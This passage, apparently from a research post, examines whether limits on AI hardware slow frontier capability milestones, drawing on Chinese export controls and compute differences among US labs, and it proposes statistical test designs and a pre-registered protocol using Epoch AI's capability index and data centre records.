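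Release dates probably understate how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and scaling01 thinks American developers spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones.

### Models that waited for chips

DeepSeek's successor to R1 is the clearest reported case of hardware delaying a particular model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release the model in May but postponed it after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. It also reported delays in labelling data, so chips may not account for the whole delay.

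Software was part of the problem. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. So even a developer with plenty of Ascend chips could have lost months to software problems.

DeepSeek improved its existing models in the meantime, but slowly. Its best ECI score rose from 139.3 in January 2025 to 144.6 in December, or about 6 points a year, while the best American models were gaining about 14 a year. The delay held back China as a whole less. Alibaba's Qwen3 had already reached 145.3 in July.

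DeepSeek finally released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* considers whether the company trained V4 on Huawei chips, and examines leaked remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, about its compute and Huawei's hardware. It also examines a claim by another Chinese company, Meituan, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now support a large training run, though perhaps more slowly or at a higher cost. DeepSeek's latest statement is about inference rather than training. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

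A shortage of chips for serving users has different effects from a shortage for training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in mid-2026 because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article. OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had run out of GPUs and would at first offer GPT-4.5 only to its highest-paying subscribers. Other paying users got it about a week later. In both cases the company had already finished the model, so the shortage limited who could use it but didn't change the date of the milestone. It could still delay the next milestone if the company moved chips from research to serving customers.

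### More compute at the American companies

American developers face the same export rules and draw on much the same pool of researchers and investors, so differences between them are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's usual trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This supports the claim, but the company gave no way to separate the effects of the two causes.

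A few months earlier, Google had looked like a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that Google and four other companies together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Yet in July 2026, scaling01 found that Google's models had fallen behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also rents out chips and runs its own products on them, so we can't tell from the amount it owns how much its researchers can use.

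OpenAI has also linked delays to limited compute. When users asked Altman in October 2024 why its next models were taking so long, he cited the models' complexity and hard choices about how to divide the company's compute. Such statements are some evidence, because outsiders can't see how a company allocates its chips. But a company has good reason to overstate the importance of hardware when it is raising money for data centres or has just paid for a huge cluster.

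xAI is the best example of more compute bringing less than expected. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that its Colossus 2 cluster would take it past Meta and Anthropic in computing power by the third quarter, as reported in The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. xAI had already used about 88 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek had used for R1, and the two models scored about the same on the ECI. This comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI, since R1 reasons at length before it answers and the tested version of Grok 3 apparently didn't. Grok 4 did much better, but GPT-5 beat it a month later with perhaps an eighth of the training compute.

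Epoch AI believes that Anthropic had significantly less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scoring 149.9 that November against 150.2. Meta had the opposite experience. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release.

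These cases show that compute doesn't determine the order in which developers finish. Similarly, GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute. The cases don't show that compute is unimportant, because all these American companies have far more of it than almost anyone else. When rivals' supplies differ by a factor of two or three, better training methods can easily decide which company leads. By the lag formula, a threefold advantage in compute gives a lead of about four months.

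### Less than a rival, or less for everyone

The export controls resemble an experiment, because a government restricted one group's hardware and left another's alone. But there is no good measurement from before they began. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so Chinese models might have been just as far behind without the controls.

Chinese developers also have less money. Brookings cites limited capital, alongside export controls, as a reason for their shortage of compute, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls. If the lag does grow to nine months, the cause will be hard to identify, because Ahmed cites both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

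A follower with a steady lag reaches milestones at the same intervals as the leader. Its intervals lengthen only if its compute grows more slowly than the leader's. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's only twofold, while both get the same sixfold yearly improvement from algorithms, the lag should grow by about three months every year. Current measurements are too imprecise to detect this reliably. Two indexes' estimates of Kimi K3's lag, for example, differ by almost four months.

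Even a precise measurement would show only what happens to a developer that has less hardware than its rivals. In a general slowdown, no developer would have better-equipped rivals to learn from. In the same example, the leader reaches a milestone every 12 months, and the follower, which can still copy the leader's algorithms, reaches one about every 16 months. If everyone's compute grew only twofold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, everyone would wait about 28 months between milestones. We can't learn from China's experience whether that would happen, because American companies have kept running experiments and Chinese developers have kept learning from them.

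The export controls hold China back in some ways that a general slowdown wouldn't. In a general slowdown, nobody would have to rewrite software for unfamiliar chips, as DeepSeek did, or lose customers to a rival with more capacity. Some of the chips that China couldn't buy also went to American companies, which probably moved the frontier further ahead and made the lag longer. These effects make the lag a less reliable guide, but being able to copy a leader probably shortens it by more than they lengthen it. China's short lag therefore probably understates the harm from a slowdown that affects everyone.

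## How to design a test that could fail

Past slowdowns and present inequalities do not settle the question. To test the claim, researchers must choose the lag and decide what result would count against the claim before they see the data.

### The naive test

Correlating milestones with supercomputer performance is a weak test, because almost anything else that rose steadily over the same period would fit about as well. In June 2023, November 2025 and June 2026, the leading machine on the TOP500 ran at 1.194, 1.809 and 2.198 exaFLOP/s, and the best ECI scores were roughly 125, 150 and 160. The correlation between the scores and the logarithm of speed is above 0.99, although nobody trained those models on the three machines.

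Using private clusters doesn't solve the problem. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons from 2018 to 2025 on a logarithmic scale, and got two nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. Any two straight lines correlate perfectly. However many models lie on them, we learn only the two slopes, which many different theories could explain.

AI progress also affects hardware, because revenue from better models pays for clusters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts frontier companies' revenue growth (excluding Google's Gemini) at 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in 2026. Pilz and colleagues describe growth in AI compute as both a cause and a result of the industry's growing economic importance.

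Finally, nobody knows the lag between a slowdown in supercomputer growth and any effect on machine learning milestones. An analyst who tries several lags and reports the best one will often find an effect that isn't there. If six lags are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

### What the usual corrections can settle

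Detrending means removing the steady growth from each series and comparing what is left. If clusters opened late in some year and milestones then came late too, a shared trend couldn't explain it. But the recent departures from trend are smaller than the likely errors in the data. Epoch AI fitted growth of 3.3× a year to its record of the largest data centres, and none of the record sites since August 2024 is more than about 20% off that line. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for these sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth only 80% of the time. The dates may also be three months off, and the trend rises 1.35-fold in three months. We would therefore learn almost nothing from a correlation near zero.

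Two series are cointegrated if they both keep rising but some combination of them doesn't drift. Headroom is a natural candidate for such a combination. If it keeps returning to about ten, something must be pulling it back. A cointegration test could show that clusters and training runs are tied together over the long run, which a correlation can't, but not which one follows the other. It also needs a history long enough for headroom to move away from ten and return several times, and six years of data may contain one such episode or none. Capability and compute are a worse pair to test, because algorithmic progress adds its own trend.

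Cluster growth "Granger-causes" milestones if its past values improve a forecast of milestones that already uses the milestones' own past. This would show which series moves first, but not that one causes the other, because companies order clusters years before the models they expect to sell. The test can also miss a real cause, because hardware may have no visible effect until headroom runs out. In any case, there isn't enough data. Allowing for lags of up to 24 months in both series means estimating 48 coefficients, and the record of the largest sites covers only about 27 months.

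All three methods also depend on ordinary ups and downs in hardware growth. A large, dated change would be much more informative.

### Design 1: a break test

Suppose that cluster growth falls sharply on a known date. Researchers take the dates of five-point ECI steps and estimate

ln(interval) = μ + δ × after + error

Here "after" is 0 for intervals that end before the break and 1 for intervals that begin at least L months after it. All other intervals are left out. The typical interval changes by a factor of e^δ.

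If training compute slows from 4.2× to 1.5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, the claim predicts that milestones will take 1.7 times as long to reach, or 3.5 times as long if algorithms slow in proportion. An estimate whose whole 90% interval lies below 1.7 would refute it. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the 1.7 falls to 1.4, so researchers have to commit to a rate beforehand to prevent a defender of the claim from explaining away a low estimate by assuming faster algorithms.

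The break date has to come from the hardware data, because a date estimated from the milestones can be too imprecise. Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible break dates in a series of 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, fitting two connected lines for each date. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The two lines beat a single line in 90% of resampled datasets on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. But the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is too wide to match to a particular change in hardware.

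That whole interval also comes before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are usually credited with the acceleration. This is probably because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, which makes a sudden jump in scores look like a bend that began earlier. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to other models, it found both a jump and a faster trend, so a break test should allow for both. Ho and colleagues add that real changes of pace may be gradual, which a search for a single break handles badly.

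The slowdown since 2023 is one possible test. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown only 2.5× a year since. ECI progress sped up over the same period, but this doesn't clearly refute the hypothesis, because the 2023 figure reflects a surge in sales of a new chip to all kinds of buyers, and the largest single sites kept growing 3.3× a year. Developers could also draw on headroom. L has to be fixed in advance because otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could keep saying that the effect hasn't arrived yet.

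The next candidate is the pause that Epoch AI projected in the growth of the largest sites, with none much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 is now bigger than projected. Epoch AI puts it at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which places it on the 3.3× trend as of late November. If it is still the largest site at the end of September 2027, it will be at 37% of the trend. Given the usual relationship between compute and ECI points, a training run that fell short by that much would lower the ECI score by only about four points. Training runs probably won't fall that far short, because if the largest ones keep growing 3.4× a year, they won't outgrow Colossus 2 until around September 2027, and a larger Google site should open in October.

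### How many milestones it takes

A break test needs many more milestones than people expect. A reasonable first assumption for a list of landmark systems is that milestones arrive at random at a constant average rate, so the intervals between them follow an exponential distribution. If the rate hasn't changed, the ratio of the mean interval after the break to the mean interval before it follows an F distribution with 2n and 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of intervals on each side.

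With ten intervals on each side, that ratio exceeds 2.12 by chance 5% of the time, so 2.12 is the threshold for significance in a one-sided test. If the true interval has doubled, the observed ratio is twice an F-distributed number, and it exceeds 2.12 when that number exceeds 1.06. This happens about 45% of the time, so the test would miss a real doubling about 55% of the time.

| Intervals on each side | Ratio needed for significance | Chance of detecting a doubling | Chance of detecting a rise of one third |
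|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.12 | 45% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.69 | 70% | 23% |
| 26 | 1.59 | 80% | 27% |
| 150 | 1.21 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The last column matters because we would expect a rise of about one third if the exponential growth rate of compute halved and algorithms were unaffected. If milestones came every four months before the break and every eight months after it, collecting 26 intervals on each side would take 26 years.

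Recent steps on the ECI have been more regular than this. The six from June 2024 to April 2026 took between 84 and 133 days, with a standard deviation of 19 days, whereas exponential intervals with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 112 days. A test would therefore need fewer steps, but it would be rash to rely on six intervals from a single period, especially as the step just before them took 464 days.

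### Why a continuous measure does better

Counting steps throws away what happens between them. The alternative is to fit a line to the record scores before the break and another to those after it, and compare the slopes. The uncertainty of each slope is

standard error = σ ÷ (√n × s)

where σ is the typical distance of a score from the line, n is the number of record models and s is the standard deviation of their release dates in years.

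Epoch AI's published fit implies that σ is about 3 points. With ten record models spread over two years, roughly the recent rate, the standard error is 1.5 points a year for one slope and 2.1 for the difference between two slopes. If progress slowed from 15 points a year to 7.5, the difference would be 3.6 standard errors, and a one-sided test would detect it 96% of the time. This test needs four years of data, two before the slowdown and two after. Using ten five-point steps on each side of the slowdown would take ten years and, under the exponential assumption, would detect the same change less than half the time.

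Errors in successive scores are correlated, but the calculation treats them as independent. Successive models are tested on many of the same benchmarks, and one company's models often share strengths that happen to raise their scores on a benchmark. If errors in neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.6 (an illustrative figure), ten scores carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. The standard error roughly doubles, and the chance of detecting the slowdown drops from 96% to a little over half. If there were no slowdown, an analyst who ignored the correlation would still report one about 20% of the time.

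Interpolating a score for every day makes this mistake easy. Two years of daily values look like 730 observations, but they come from about ten releases. A longer window helps a lot because it contains more models and spreads them further apart. With three years on each side, the chance of detecting a halving rises to about 95%, even with the correlated errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 11.3 points a year, the slope we would expect if algorithms were unaffected, we need about four years on each side.

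### Design 2: a hazard model

A break test that uses only completed intervals is biased against the claim. If milestones slow down, the longest waits are the ones most likely to be unfinished when the analysis is done. A hazard model avoids this by using every month, including months in which nothing happened. For p, the chance of a milestone in a given month, researchers would fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln g + γ × ln H + κ × w

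where g is the yearly growth factor of the largest clusters and H is headroom, both measured L months earlier, and w is the number of months since the last milestone.

The rival theories imply different values of β. With a milestone every four months, p is about one quarter. If g falls from 5 to 2.2 and intervals double, p falls to one eighth, which corresponds to a β of about 1.05. If intervals lengthen by only a third, β is about 0.46. If hardware doesn't matter, β is zero. The values 1.05 and 0.46 apply when headroom is nearly exhausted, and β should be close to zero when there is plenty of headroom. The claim would fail if, in months with headroom below two, the 90% interval for β lay entirely below 0.46.

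The hardware data would come from Epoch AI's data centre database and the milestones from the ECI. The number of milestones limits how precise the estimates can be, however many months of data there are. A common rule of thumb is at least ten events per coefficient, so estimating three coefficients would take 30 milestones, or ten years at the recent pace.

Tracking several developers separately would provide more milestones, but developers copy one another's methods, so their milestones aren't independent. Their compute has also grown at similar rates, which leaves little contrast to test. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts yearly growth in compute spending at 4× for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

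Errors in g are a more serious problem, because noise in an explanatory variable pulls its coefficient towards zero. When Epoch AI simulated the errors in its site data, the estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. Month-to-month growth is even noisier. If we fitted a hazard model to such data, the claim could appear false just because the hardware estimates are poor, so g should be averaged over at least a year.

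### Design 3: difference-in-differences

When a shock cuts the hardware supply of some developers but not others, researchers can compare how much each group's progress changed:

effect = (constrained after − constrained before) − (unconstrained after − unconstrained before)

Anything that speeds up or slows down both groups equally, such as a new published method, cancels out. Suppose the constrained group's compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year while everyone's algorithms still improve sixfold a year. A group that had been gaining 14 ECI points a year should then gain about 10, a predicted effect of about −4 points a year. If the 90% interval for the measured effect lies entirely above −4, this version of the claim is refuted.

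The American licence requirement for NVIDIA's H20 chip, imposed in April 2025, shows how fragile the estimate can be. The table compares the best Chinese and American scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 data, over the year before the rule and the eight months after it:

| Treatment of the scores | China, before → after (points a year) | US, before → after (points a year) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
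| Record on the day, split at 15 April | 21.9 → 8.9 | 16.8 → 14.9 | −11.1 |
| Record on the day, split at 17 April | 21.9 → 8.9 | 19.5 → 10.8 | −4.3 |
| Interpolated, split at 15 April | 14.9 → 8.9 | 18.9 → 11.4 | +1.5 |

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, so moving the split by two days moves o3's gain from one period to the other. Interpolation removes both this problem and the apparent harm to China.

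None of the three estimates is very reliable. The method assumes that the two groups would have kept the same difference in pace without the shock, but by the first measure China was already catching up before April. Eight months is also too short, since developers could keep using chips they already had. Even a good estimate would measure only the disadvantage of having less computing power than one's rivals.

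Construction delays within one country would be a better source of shocks, because bad weather or a late power connection has little to do with the quality of a company's models. Researchers could measure these delays using Epoch AI's dated projections. In June 2026, Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus to reach the equivalent of a million H100s by October, but the current database lists 770,000. OpenAI's Abilene site was on schedule, at just over a million, and Colossus 2 exceeded its projection by a third.

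Researchers could test whether developers whose sites are late then gain fewer ECI points than developers whose sites are on time. Meta's shortfall is only about as large as Epoch AI's stated error, so a single case won't be enough, though data from several years of delays might be.

### Design 4: a forecast registered in advance

The simplest protection against a flexible analysis is to publish the predictions first. The forecast has to be conditional, because nobody knows how fast compute will grow. Researchers would register a formula for each theory and insert the measured growth rate later. If r is the slope of the ECI before the slowdown, compute growth falls from g₀ to g₁ and algorithms improve by a factor a each year, the predicted slopes are:

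- no change: r
- intervals lengthen partly: r × (ln g₁ + ln a) ÷ (ln g₀ + ln a)
- intervals lengthen in proportion: r × ln g₁ ÷ ln g₀

Whitfill and colleagues have already put a version of the third prediction into a public web tool that converts any path of compute into a path for the time horizon.

If r is 15 points a year, a is 6 and compute growth falls from 5× to 2.2× a year, the ECI should gain 30, 23 or 15 points over two years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the recent slope, 13 to 18 points a year, adds an error of about 3 points over two years. Combining that with the usual scatter of 3 points gives a forecast error of about 4.2 points.

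An actual gain of 22 points would be about six times as likely under "partly" as under "no change", and about four times as likely under "partly" as under "in proportion". That would be useful evidence but wouldn't settle the question. After one year the predictions would be only 4 points apart, too close to tell apart given the noise.

We would reject the claim if, after a measured slowdown in compute, "no change" were at least 20 times as likely as either alternative. A 30-point gain in two years wouldn't be enough, since it is only about four times as likely under "no change" as under "partly", so the forecast would have to run for longer.

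### Placebo checks

Each design should also be run on cases where no effect can exist, because a method that finds one there is unreliable.

The simplest placebo is a false break date. If an analyst repeats the break test on 19 dates when hardware growth didn't change, the real date should produce a larger slowdown than any of them. That would happen by chance one time in 20. But dates a month apart share nearly all their data, and the ECI starts in 2022, so this check will be weak for some years because the index covers only a few separate windows.

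Another check is to rerun the test with hardware growth that shouldn't affect the milestones. The TOP500's turnover fell to a record low in November 2026, but frontier developers don't train on those machines. If the test shows that breaks in the TOP500 delay ECI milestones, it is probably picking up a shared trend. Cluster growth in 2028 also can't have caused milestones in 2026, so if it predicts them, the likely reason is that revenue from successful models funds clusters.

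Fields that need little compute provide another check. A shortage of AI clusters shouldn't affect the playing strength of chess programs on one fixed, ordinary computer. If growth in that strength slows at the same time as growth in the ECI, the cause is something broader, such as a loss of funding or researchers.

Small language models are another possible placebo, but an imperfect one, because slower compute growth could also mean fewer experiments, which would slow algorithmic progress for models of every size. If small models keep improving while the frontier slows, hardware is affecting progress mainly through the size of training runs. If both slow down, having fewer experiments is a possible cause.

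### Runs that nobody publishes

Grok 4's training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, but developers have almost certainly done larger ones since the model's release. Colossus 2, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits, nine times the total for Grok 4. The largest run may therefore have grown anywhere from not at all to ninefold between July 2025 and November 2026. Ninefold growth over that period would be about fivefold a year.

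Estimates of training compute vary too widely for it to be the main explanatory variable. Researchers should use cluster capacity instead, which is much harder to hide because data centres are visible in satellite images. They can then repeat the analysis with the lowest and highest estimates of training compute. If the conclusion depends on which estimate they use, the data don't support a conclusion.

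A test that uses the database should account for changes in its coverage. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 and, after adding sites, 44% in September. Better coverage alone would have raised the total capacity listed by about 70%. The record for the largest single site is much less sensitive to this, because the researchers looked for the biggest sites first.

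Unpublished models create a similar problem for milestones. If a company says how long its staff used a model before release, researchers should repeat the analysis using the date when staff began using it.

### When AI speeds up research

A hardware slowdown could hold back AI capabilities without showing up in the overall trend, because AI systems are speeding up research at the same time. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, compute has contributed about 0.27 units of capability a year and algorithms 0.30. Halving compute's contribution would remove 0.135 units a year, and algorithmic progress would need to speed up by only about 45% to hide that loss completely. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has recently sped up by a factor of 1.9, which would be more than enough.

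Subtracting the effect of AI directly would be difficult. The acceleration estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Spending on coding agents is easier to observe, but Epoch AI says it has been doubling roughly every month at OpenAI, so using it would bring back the problem of shared trends.

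Comparing large and small models avoids some of this problem. If AI helps researchers find better algorithms, models of all sizes should improve, whereas a hardware limit on the largest training runs should hold back only the frontier. Researchers could track the gap between the best ECI score overall and the best score among models trained with less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Slower growth in the largest runs should narrow that gap, even if AI keeps the frontier on trend.

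This control is imperfect because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, and some algorithms help large models more. It would also miss any effect of running fewer experiments, because that would affect both groups.

The analysis should also track individual developers. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's models defined the frontier for long enough after the company's 2024 acceleration that its change of pace looked like the whole field's. A change in which developer leads could similarly hide a hardware effect.

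### A recommended protocol

The best single test is a break test on the slope of the ECI, with a registered forecast to interpret the result. The hazard model needs too many milestones. Difference-in-differences is a useful fallback if no general slowdown occurs.

The main outcome would be the best ECI score of any public model, using a fixed version of the index. Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, and it reported that seven of those added around the start of July 2026 feed into the index. Revisions can change the date of a milestone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the first model to pass 130 points in the later version, but in the December 2025 version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed that score four weeks before it. METR's time horizon should be a secondary outcome until its longest tasks are reliable. METR also corrected an error in its published estimates in March 2026, so researchers should archive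 that dataset too.

The protocol would measure hardware by the largest single site in Epoch AI's data centre database, which is free to download. A break begins when this record falls below half of the 3.3× trend, and it counts only if the record stays there for 12 months. The 2027 pause shouldn't qualify, because Colossus 2 would drop below half the trend in early July and larger sites should arrive by November.

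A real break could follow soon afterwards. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will hold the record from January 2028 with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. If nothing larger opens, the record will fall below half the trend in April 2028. By then the largest training runs would need about 3.1 million H100 equivalents if they had kept to their own trend, so they would outgrow Hyperion within a few more months. A model is released about six months after its cluster starts up, which brings the total lag to less than a year. L can therefore be set to the 12 months needed to confirm the break. That estimate could be wrong, so researchers should register one alternative lag of 30 months and test each lag at the 2.5% level.

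On that assumption, the schedule would be:

| Date | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Publish the formulas, the rate of algorithmic progress, the lags and the analysis code; archive the ECI, time-horizon and data centre files |
| 31 January 2028 | Run the whole analysis on the 2027 pause as a rehearsal, in which no slowdown should be detectable |
| April 2029 | Confirm or reject the hardware break, and start measuring the new slope |
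| April 2032 | First verdict, mainly on "in proportion" |
| April 2033 | Final verdict, including "partly" |

The slope before the break should be estimated from data starting in September 2024, so that the arrival of reasoning models doesn't distort it. If the growth rate of compute halves, and errors are as correlated as in the earlier example, a single test at the 5% level would have about a 98% chance of detecting a proportional slowdown by April 2032 and about a 74% chance of detecting a partial one by April 2033. Testing two lags would lower both figures somewhat, as would a drop in the number of record models, which is likely if progress slows.

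The claim fails if the 90% interval for the new slope is entirely above the "partly" prediction and the gap between large and small models hasn't narrowed. It passes if the new slope is significantly lower than the old one, the gap has narrowed or both groups have slowed, and the placebo tests show no effect. Any other result is inconclusive. If the largest sites stay close to their trend, there will be no break to test, and researchers should use the archived projections to study construction delays instead.
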